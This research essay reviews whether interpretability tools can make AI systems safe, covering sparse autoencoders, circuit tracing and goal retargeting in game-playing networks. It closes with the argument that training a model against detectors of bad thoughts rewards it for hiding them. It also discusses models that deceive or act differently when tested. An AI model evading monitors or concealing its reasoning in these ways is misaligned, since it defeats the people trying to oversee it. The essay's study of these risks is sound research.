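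The researchers learned more once they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Classifiers built from a few interpretable features mostly failed to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors usually worked better.

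Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study why models make things up, and came across features that seemed to track whether a model had information about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or answer easy questions with "I don't know". The researchers could have trained a probe for this property, but only after someone had thought of it.

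This pattern has some exceptions. One study found that autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. Charbel-Raphaël mentions a company, Sieve, that claims to use autoencoders to control a coding model more precisely than other methods allow, with almost no side effects on unrelated prompts.

The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them, and gave them a lower priority. That seems right for detecting a known danger. But Olah's plan depends on finding dangers nobody has thought of, which is what autoencoders do best.

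### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

In his 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël, Rohin Shah gave examples of the "affordances", or new capabilities, that he hoped interpretability would provide. It could help AI systems criticise each other's thinking in a debate, and let adversaries find the consideration that decides a model's answer and design situations that change it. It could also let investigators work out whether an early accident came from deception, a badly specified goal or ignorance. This last use closely resembles what Google DeepMind now calls the science of misalignment.

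Shah thought that working on practical tasks would show which problems matter, though he did not claim that interpretability would beat other methods on those tasks at that point. He was becoming less excited about working out more small circuits by hand, since each new project used the same well-tested techniques.

Richard Ngo wants much more freedom for research. He thinks that people in AI safety plan backwards from a desired result too often, while most machine learning researchers do it too little. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he extended his argument about electricity to the new programme. He suggested that Newton and Darwin might never have found their theories if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. He also complained that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve alignment and had settled for small improvements.

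Shah answered that some people do think small improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. Another commenter asked whether open-ended curiosity had also produced dangerous AI. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set that goal aside to pursue better scores.

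The team at Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team wants some researchers to continue this work, but thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. One more person would therefore probably achieve more by working on a practical problem.

Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. A better argument for Ngo's view would compare how often open-ended and practical research succeed in a young field, but neither side offers that comparison.

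### Judging progress without an end goal

The pragmatic programme doesn't answer Charbel-Raphaël's original complaint. Without a description of the finished work, researchers can't tell how much of it remains. A team could suppress test awareness in one model, explain a strange incident in another, and build a better probe for a third without getting closer to knowing when a powerful model is safe to release.

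People who want deep understanding make a different objection. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in which Gao defends full understanding, appeared only days after the team's announcement. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the programme judges interpretability against methods that avoid the extra work of looking inside models. Research then continues only if it beats those methods on a chosen score, whether or not it explains anything. Some work may both score badly and explain little. For example, natural language autoencoders can describe thoughts a model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular description.

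The team replies that practical tasks can also measure understanding. In an auditing game, researchers try to work out what a model is hiding. Researchers who think they understand a behaviour can also test that by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop it, then trying the change. The team would welcome a complicated method based on reverse engineering if it did better on such tests. The team also argues that the ambitious programme lacked a good measure of progress. A sparse autoencoder with no reconstruction error would be a great achievement, but nobody could say what it meant to reduce the error from one imperfect level to another.

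The studies by Sheshadri, Karvonen and their colleagues support this reply. Both used practical tests, which clearly showed that the interpretability tools failed to help. That result was unwelcome to people who build such tools, and better reconstruction scores would not have revealed it.

But these tests compare one tool with another, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the best available tool is good enough. The pragmatists could set a standard for a specific use, such as requiring a probe to catch a certain share of attempted sabotage in realistic trials. Greenblatt thinks bottom-up reverse engineering probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and he sees a clearer route to usefulness for methods that study a model's behaviour at a higher level. A standard based on trials would still leave open how a company could trust a model that can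 recognise them.

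## How complete the understanding has to be, and how complete it is

The end goals need very different amounts of understanding, so the same research result can be a success for one and almost worthless for another. An auditor who understands half of a model can still find a problem in that half, but Olah's plan fails if its list of features omits a single dangerous one.

| End goal | Half the model understood | Nine tenths | Nearly all |
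|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about every situation (full reverse engineering or Olah's list) | No claim | No claim | No claim until someone shows that the remaining gaps are harmless |
| Retargeting the search | Possible only if that half contains the search, its goal and the new target | Same condition, better odds | Probably possible, if the model has a search |
| Relaxed adversarial training | The overseer can't clear even a good model | Probably the same | The overseer can clear a good model if the rest is too small to do harm |
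| Microscope AI | People learn something, but can't rule out hidden optimisation | People learn more, with the same doubt | People might also be able to rule out optimisation |
| Audits | Auditors find some problems | They find more | A clean audit becomes strong evidence |

If the search, its goal and the new target together consist of ten parts, and researchers understand a random half of the model, the chance that they understand all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. The chance rises to 35% if they understand nine tenths of the model, and to 90% if they understand 99%. An auditor may need to recognise only one of the ten parts of a dangerous plan, and the chance of that is 99.9% even if researchers understand only half the model.

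Researchers have caught small deceptions with only a partial understanding of a model. When asked for something like the cosine of 23423, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes appears to do the calculation. Anthropic's researchers found signs that the model was guessing by working backwards from an answer the user had suggested, according to *what is the functional role of sae errors*.

Rare features are the hardest to find, so the gaps aren't random, and an auditor could miss every part of a rarely used deceptive plan at once. Developers who want to retarget a model have an advantage because they can choose which parts to study. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) extract only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large component. To isolate the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS,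 the code that styles web pages, they needed about 7% of the computation that a full decomposition had taken. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised passages with negligible side effects. A goal would be much harder to isolate than a memorised passage, since nobody knows in advance which inputs activate it.

### Greenblatt's standard for ambitious success

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has given the most concrete account of how much bottom-up reverse engineering would have to explain. Researchers would first divide the model into parts of some kind. They should then be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part in isolation, well enough to account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" applied to it. Finally, they would combine these explanations to answer questions such as whether the model is deceptively aligned.

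Training selects one set of weights from a vast number of possibilities, and each bit of optimisation halves the possibilities that remain. Nobody can count these bits directly, so Greenblatt proposes a rough test. If an explanation accounts for 90% of the bits, people should be able to use it to build an AI that works as well as the original would have after 90% of its training. He adds that the missing 10% must not be predictably more important than the rest. Otherwise, researchers could meet the 90% standard by explaining grammar and general knowledge while leaving out the model's plans.

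He also estimates how long the explanation would be. Human concepts allow some compression, but he expects the explanation to be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. If each of a trillion parameters counts as one bit, and a word carries about ten bits, the length is

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{1{,}000 \times 10\ \text{bits per word}} = 10^{8}\ \text{words}.$$

At 500 words a page, that makes 200,000 pages. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would finish in a little over three years. This estimate is a minimum and depends heavily on the first assumption. At 16 bits per parameter, a common storage format, the total would be 3.2 million pages. Greenblatt doesn't require anyone to hold all this in mind, as long as people can query it.

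Random selection is the most demanding part of the standard. He thinks that researchers have picked the parts that were easiest to explain, and that even so their explanations usually perform worse than a far smaller model would. He would consider the field much closer to success if it could explain randomly chosen parts moderately well, even if that took enormous labour.

### Three ways to score an explanation

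The simplest score for a sparse autoencoder is variance explained, the share of the variation in the original activations that the rebuilt ones capture. This score treats every direction in the activations alike, even though a small change in one direction may alter the model's answer while a large change in another does nothing.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's output. A language model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Researchers put the explanation in place of the part it explains and measure the loss again. They also measure the loss with that part removed altogether, and calculate

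$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. Replacing one part of it with an explanation of that part raises the loss to 2.10, and removing the part raises it to 10. The explanation then recovers $(10 - 2.10)/(10 - 2.00)$, or 98.75% of the loss. The score is this high mainly because removing the part raises the loss so much. If removal had raised the loss only to 4, the same explanation would have scored 95%.

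The third measure asks how much training compute would produce a model as good as the one with the explanation in place. Improvements in loss become very expensive as models get better. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, the equivalent share of compute in this example is

$$\left(\frac{2.00}{2.10}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{2.00}{2.10}\right)^{20} \approx 0.38.$$

An explanation that recovers 98.75% of the loss is only as good as a model trained on 38% of the compute. To reach Greenblatt's target of 90% of the compute, the explanation would have to recover 99.87% of the loss, which means a loss no higher than about 2.011.

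The gap can be even wider in real models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model was only equivalent to one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

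Variance explained can also rank methods in the wrong order. *ReSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders that explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve more of the model's performance when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders on the small model Gemma-3 1B and found that reconstruction quality was almost unrelated to how well researchers could predict the joint effect of several features (correlations from −0.114 to 0.028).

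Equivalent compute is the most informative of the three measures, but it is still an average. Suppose an explanation leaves out a trigger that appears once in 100 million tokens and adds 10 to the loss each time. The average loss rises by $10/10^{8}$, or 0.0000001, which no experiment would detect. An explanation can therefore score almost perfectly on any of these measures and still have the kind of gap that would invalidate a worst-case claim.

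### What researchers have explained so far

Early work on causal scrubbing showed that the percentage of loss recovered can make an explanation look better than it is. Researchers had worked out by hand how a tiny transformer decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, and they tested their account by scrubbing the model. The broad claims recovered 88–93% of the loss. A more detailed version recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.573 that a program would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving the same probability.

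The researchers still thought their explanation was meaningful, because the model is so confident that a few wrong answers raise its loss enormously. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also used the percentage of loss recovered to score its hypotheses about heads that copy earlier text.

Anthropic's 2024 dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet was a big advance in scale, but it covered one layer and explained about two thirds of the variance there. Charbel-Raphaël commented that a model rebuilt from so little would be very poor. Templeton and colleagues also found that about 2% of features were inactive in the dictionary with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million features therefore yielded only about four times as many working ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI largely fixed this problem in their GPT-4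 dictionary, where 7% of features were inactive.

Even a working feature may not fit its label. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only when the feature is very active, which the commenter estimated by eye to be less than 10% of the time. The commenter also doubted that dictionaries of such features could find a feature that researchers specified in advance, or all the features in an area such as safety.

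In March 2025, Anthropic extended its coverage from one layer to most of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas example. The method replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoder features and draws an "attribution graph" of how the features influence each other on a given prompt. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the score. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in this model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

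Such errors compound from layer to layer. To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features missed as "error nodes". The output then matches the original exactly, but nobody can say what an error node means or what caused it. In one example graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone. They then prune each graph to make it readable, typically removing 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained.

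The graphs also treated the model's attention as fixed and didn't explain it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the answer. Anthropic has since introduced a way to break down attention as well.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The estimate is useful for deciding whether to try the method, but it doesn't measure coverage, because the researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying.

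By 2026 researchers could take apart the weight matrices in every layer of a language model, though only a small one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, worked on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that turn tokens into activations and activations back into predictions, which make up more than half of the total. They rewrote each of the remaining 24 weight matrices, $W$, as a sum of very simple matrices,

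$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are single columns of numbers. A second network learned to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. During training, an adversary partly or wholly removed the supposedly unneeded pieces in whatever combination did most damage, and the method had to find pieces that would survive this. The result was about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model uses 205 on an average token.

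| What the researchers ran | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the needed pieces, under several definitions of "needed" | 2.94–3.02 | 8.0–11.8% |

The 82.4% mostly shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The last row is a better test of the explanation, because it measures how the model performs when it can use only what the researchers say it uses.

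Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced the matrices in every layer and not just one layer's activations. But their model is tiny next to GPT-4, and they warn that the figures are comparable only if both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The decomposition also became much less accurate under stronger attack. The gap between its predictions and the original model's, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of removals and 25.3 after 160 steps. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, but they describe this one as clearly not robust at that level.

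These scores also measure how well the pieces can replace the model, before anyone has explained what each piece does. Bushnaq and colleagues found the pieces highly interpretable and edited the ones involved in predicting emotions by hand, but they traced only a few behaviours in detail, such as choosing between "his" and "her". Greenblatt's 90% applies to the explanations themselves, so even this small model falls far short of his standard. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have cleaner circuits, but they are also small, and OpenAI trained them specially to be readable.

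### Whether AI can explain the rest

A language model could write 200,000 pages quickly, so the hard part is making sure they are correct. Even people make mistakes in easy cases. Ameisen and colleagues labelled features for adding two-digit numbers by looking only at examples of text. When they checked the features on every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled several. One feature they thought stood for sums ending in 5 really detected a 6 being added to a 9.

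Automatic scoring can miss such errors. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored high with an earlier automated method because it covers every case where the feature is active, though it also covers many where it isn't. They also tried a method that needs less compute and writes explanations as patterns of tokens. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's matches were correct, and the pattern matched 56% of the feature's activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

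AI agents can now also design experiments and revise their hypotheses as a researcher would. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a system that explains the components of a circuit. Its explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but the paper found problems with using this agreement as a test. One problem, which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also notes, is that an agent may remember the published answer. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, for example, has been public since 2022. *Pitfalls* proposes a test that needs no expert answer, based on whether components with similar descriptions are interchangeable in the model. Most benchmarks only test whether a method can locate a circuit, which is easier to score than an explanation of what its components do.

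Practical tests provide little evidence that automation has closed the gap. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, for example, AI systems predicted a model's behaviour no better with interpretability tools than without them. Better agents may do more with the same tools, but even perfect labels can't restore information that the decomposition has lost. An AI that correctly explained all 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would still be explaining the equivalent of a model trained on a tenth of GPT-4's compute. To explain more of the model, AI would have to help invent better decompositions.

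### Whether the unexplained part is noise

If the missing part of an explanation is random noise, researchers can ignore it, and they understand more than their scores suggest. When Gao and his colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as autoencoders grow, their curves fitted the data much better when they included some error that would remain at any size. They suggested that this error could come from unstructured noise in the activations, but it could also come from structure that autoencoders can't represent.

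*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, splits the error into the part that a linear formula can predict from the original activations and the rest. The predictable part seems to consist mostly of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet and "dense" features, which are active too often to suit a sparse dictionary. The autoencoder itself seems to introduce most of the rest. If so, some of the error is real structure that a better dictionary could capture, and some is an artefact of the autoencoder.

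Later studies support the first half of this account. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 with ones trained only on clinical text. The general ones missed linear structure that they could in principle have learned. The clinical ones left less unexplained, and what they left contained less of this structure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text similarly missed some useful structure when tested on computer code, most clearly in features that respond to blank space. The structure an autoencoder misses therefore depends partly on its training data, and nobody has a dataset of the situations in which a future model might misbehave.

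The best evidence for noise comes from *ScopeSAE* (2026), which describes an autoencoder whose reconstructions give a slightly lower loss than the original activations. Most of what the autoencoder discards lies in directions that have little to do with predicting the next token, and restoring that part makes the predictions worse. But restoring only the discarded part that does bear on prediction lowered the loss by 0.111. In the invented example above, a difference of 0.10 separated the full model from one trained on 38% of the compute, so even this small part may matter a good deal. Directions that seem useless for predicting ordinary text could also matter in rare situations.

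The remainder mattered in one of Ameisen and colleagues' own examples. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. When they tried to trace how it had recognised the request, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

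## Whether trained models contain a goal that can be found and changed

Researchers could explain every part of a model and still find no single part that holds its goal. Retargeting the search would then be impossible, because it requires a goal and a planner that developers can edit separately. Microscope AI instead requires a model with no planner, or one whose knowledge people can use without the planner. Most experiments on this question use networks that play games, because the possible goals there are few and easy to recognise.

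### A model in three parts

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger described the structure he would like to find in a trained model. He conjectures that the most competitive models will be coherent optimisers. If so, it should be possible to divide such a model into a world model (what it knows), an optimisation procedure (how it looks for good actions) and an objective (what it counts as good).

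1. They design the network with a separate piece for each job.
2. They inspect the trained network to check that each piece does only its own job. For example, all the knowledge of the world should be in the world model.
3. They reward the model during training for passing this inspection.

The overseer then judges the objective. To test whether the other two pieces favour particular values, Hubinger suggests adapting existing measures of an action's impact, such as attainable utility preservation. This test matters because a model with a good objective can still search badly. For example, an assistant might aim at what the customer wants but have a planner that never considers asking them.

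Hubinger's alternative, a purely predictive model, would consist of a world model alone. He thinks the world model may be one of the easiest pieces to extract, since researchers can look for the part of the network that shares the most information with the outside world. Extracting it could help even if the model does optimise. If overseers knew how the model represents the differences between training and deployment, they could use the model only in situations where it can't distinguish the two.

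All this depends on a clean division. Nobody designed the game-playing networks below to have one, so they show what ordinary training produces.

### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. It was still good at mazes, but it had not reliably learned the intended goal.

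In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could use three distances to predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which an efficient planner would ignore because the network can't walk through walls. The network seems to have had two goals, with the nearness of the cheese helping to determine which one it pursued.

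The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of them tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, and the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases.

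They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place of their choosing. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. Mini and colleagues did not report how often it arrived. They measured how likely it was to make each correct move on the direct route to a chosen square, and took the geometric mean:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

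where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of $n$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, $P$ averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited one activation, and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the eleven channels. If every move had these probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% or 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after a detour, so these are not success rates, but the researchers clearly had only partial control.

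The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues call this retargeting, but they may only have given the network a false belief about where the cheese was, which would change where it went without changing its goal. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector often made the network behave as if the cheese were hidden, but adding it had no effect on how strongly the network pursued cheese.

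A similar vector for the top right corner comes closer to changing a goal. Adding it made the network more likely to head for the corner, though subtracting it did not have the opposite effect. But the researchers obtained this vector by comparing two mazes with different layouts, so adding it may also have changed what the network represented about the maze.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a better place to look for planning. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a separate search program, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess. To find out whether the network considers future moves or just recognises promising patterns, they selected about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker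 version could not.

The network has separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers focused on the square where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply, and replaced its activations with ones from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the network's preference for the correct first move enough to lower its probability from, for example, 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

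They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

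Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

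This is a problem for microscope AI. Developers trained the network to predict which moves an earlier system's search would favour, and it learned to look ahead by itself. Hubinger had suspected that a model might need to optimise to predict an expert's moves. Training a model only to predict evidently doesn't guarantee that it won't plan, so the developers of a microscope would have to check whether theirs does.

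A different problem for retargeting is that look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

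The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, the player's estimated chances were better after the correct move than after the one the network chose. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its preference for safety, it found the correct move in 71.7% of them.

Developers who retargeted only the look-ahead would therefore leave in place a preference for safe play that could still override it. Hubinger's division has the same problem, because an overseer who checked only the look-ahead and the estimate of who will win would miss this preference, which affects what the network aims for but isn't part of either.

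### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

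Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to abandon those that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

They then tried to change the plans by adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations, using levels with a short route and a long one. The aim was to make the agent plan the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long route itself in 90–99% of attempts and pushed a box along one in 56–81%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 4–34%. This control was much more precise than in the maze, but an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level, so the successful edits changed its route without changing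 its goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the algorithm in an agent of the same type. Of its 96 channels, 59 store the plan. For example, if a "right" channel is strongly active at some square, the agent will push a box to the right when it gets there. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

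The weights connecting the channels extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. The researchers used this understanding to improve the agent. They had trained it on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. It's hard to see how an agent that had only memorised useful positions could do that.

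Even this agent doesn't divide neatly into Hubinger's three pieces. The weights that extend a path belong to the search, but they also encode how each move changes a box's position, which is knowledge of the world. They include a heuristic too, because the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning.

The goal isn't in one place either. Other weights start paths at the targets and boxes, and signals from the targets stop the paths from running past them. Someone could probably make the agent push a box to the wrong square by faking a target, much as Mini and colleagues faked the cheese. To give it the goal of pushing boxes into corners, they would have to change the weights that start and stop the paths.

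These results are more encouraging for using a model as a microscope. Taufeeque and colleagues could read some of the rules of Sokoban from weights that are also used for planning. People may be able to learn from a world model even if they can't separate it from the rest of the network, but they would lose the safety that comes from having no planner.

### What steering changes in a language model

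Lindsey and colleagues found planning on a small scale in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". When they switched on features for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

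Of these experiments, this one is in one respect the closest to retargeting, because the model built a new sentence to reach a new goal. But the goal was only a few words away, and the model chooses a new one for each line. In Wentworth's terms, the researchers changed an inner call to the search, not the outermost one.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a way to steer character traits in a model, such as malice and flattery. The researchers found a direction for each trait by giving the model some instructions that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, then taking the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding this direction to the activations while the model ran made its answers show more of the trait, and subtracting it made them show less.

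Subtracting a direction shifts a tendency, which is easier than replacing a goal. Suppose an assistant aims for high customer ratings and flatters people to get them. If developers subtract the direction for flattery, the compliments may stop, but the assistant could start offering refunds it has no authority to give. If they had instead changed its goal to meeting the customer's needs, it would use its skills to find out what those needs were, and would try another way of helping if the first one failed. Scores for individual answers can't show which change was made, because the assistant would flatter less in both cases.

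When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing its representation of being in a test, they seem to have changed how the model represented its situation, without finding or editing any goal.

Charbel-Raphaël first dismissed this kind of control as a new form of prompt engineering or fine-tuning. He later thought he had been overconfident, and that it might allow better control than those methods. It may well be useful to a company that only wants its model to flatter users less, since that doesn't require finding a goal. But reducing flattery this way is little evidence that the company could find a goal in the model.

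### A general search or many specialised habits

These experiments are strong evidence that trained networks can do more than react to their current input. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without a built-in planner, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path-extending weights in four other agents they trained separately. Bush and colleagues saw the agent form plans in levels with more boxes than it had trained on, and in levels where walls appeared and disappeared. Someone who expects trained networks to develop general search could see this planning as an early form of it.

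But each planner is closely tied to its own game. The Sokoban agent's weights are specialised for pushing boxes, a habit of playing safe can override the chess network's look-ahead, and the maze network switches between goals partly according to how near the cheese is. This is roughly what Shah predicted in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. These networks are better described as having specialised habits with some local planning.

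That doesn't settle what happens in more general models, because each of these networks had one goal throughout its training and so had no use for a replaceable one. Wentworth expects general search in models that face many different problems, as language models do. Language models also take on new goals whenever someone gives them a new instruction. They might do this with a single planner that accepts any goal or with a very large number of habits triggered by different kinds of request, and the rhyming experiment is compatible with both.

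### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could start with a version of Sokoban in which the goal changes from level to level. An instruction might tell the agent to push the red boxes onto circles, or the blue boxes against a wall. Some combinations, such as blue boxes onto circles, would never appear in training. After finding where the agent represents its current goal, the researchers would write one of the missing combinations into its activations and leave the instruction unchanged. They could score the result as

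$$R = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{neither}}}{s_{\text{told}} - s_{\text{neither}}},$$

where $s_{\text{edited}}$ is how often the agent achieves the new goal after the edit, $s_{\text{told}}$ is how often it does so when the instruction states that goal, and $s_{\text{neither}}$ is how often it does so by accident. If these are 70%, 80% and 5%, then $R$ is about 87%, and the edit works almost as well as an instruction.

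| Test | If the agent has a general search | If it has many specialised habits |
|---|---|---|
| Write in a goal that never appeared in training | $R$ is close to 100% | $R$ is close to 0, and the agent drifts back to familiar goals |
| Block the usual route after the edit | It finds another route to the new goal | It gets stuck or returns to an old goal |
| Disable the parts that plan for one familiar goal | It gets worse at every goal | It stays good at most other goals |

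The researchers would also need to use probes to check that the agent still represented the boxes, walls and circles correctly, because they might only have misled it about the board, as probably happened in the maze. If the agent fails at the new combination even when told to attempt it, the score means little, though the failure would be evidence against the agent using a general search.

A high score would be more informative than a low one, because an edit can fail when researchers miss some copies of a goal. The maze network, for example, tracked the cheese in at least eleven channels and probably elsewhere too.

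Researchers could then repeat the test on a language model that carries out long tasks on a computer, and measure $R$ after ten, a hundred and a thousand steps. A model that drops the new goal after ten steps might still have a general search, but retargeting that search once would not make the model safe.

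## Whether the tools keep working when models are trained on them

If editing a model's goal once isn't enough, developers would have to check and correct it repeatedly during training. Relaxed adversarial training and Olah's feedback on process would go further by including the tools' results in the penalty or reward. A tool that works on an ordinary model may stop working once developers use its results in training. Audits avoid this danger only if developers keep the audit results out of training.

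### Why training might teach a model to hide

The case against training on these tools is an argument about selection.

1. Training keeps whatever changes improve a model's score.
2. Every detector misses some bad thoughts.
3. A model can therefore improve its score by having fewer bad thoughts, or by having them in a form the detector misses.
4. Both changes earn the same score, so the score itself gives training no reason to prefer the honest one.
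5. Some of the training will therefore go into hiding, and a low score will gradually stop being evidence that the model is safe.

When a model is trained against a detector of bad thoughts, training reinforces any change that makes the detector miss one, even if the model has no desire to hide anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He grants that such training also produces some better-aligned thoughts.

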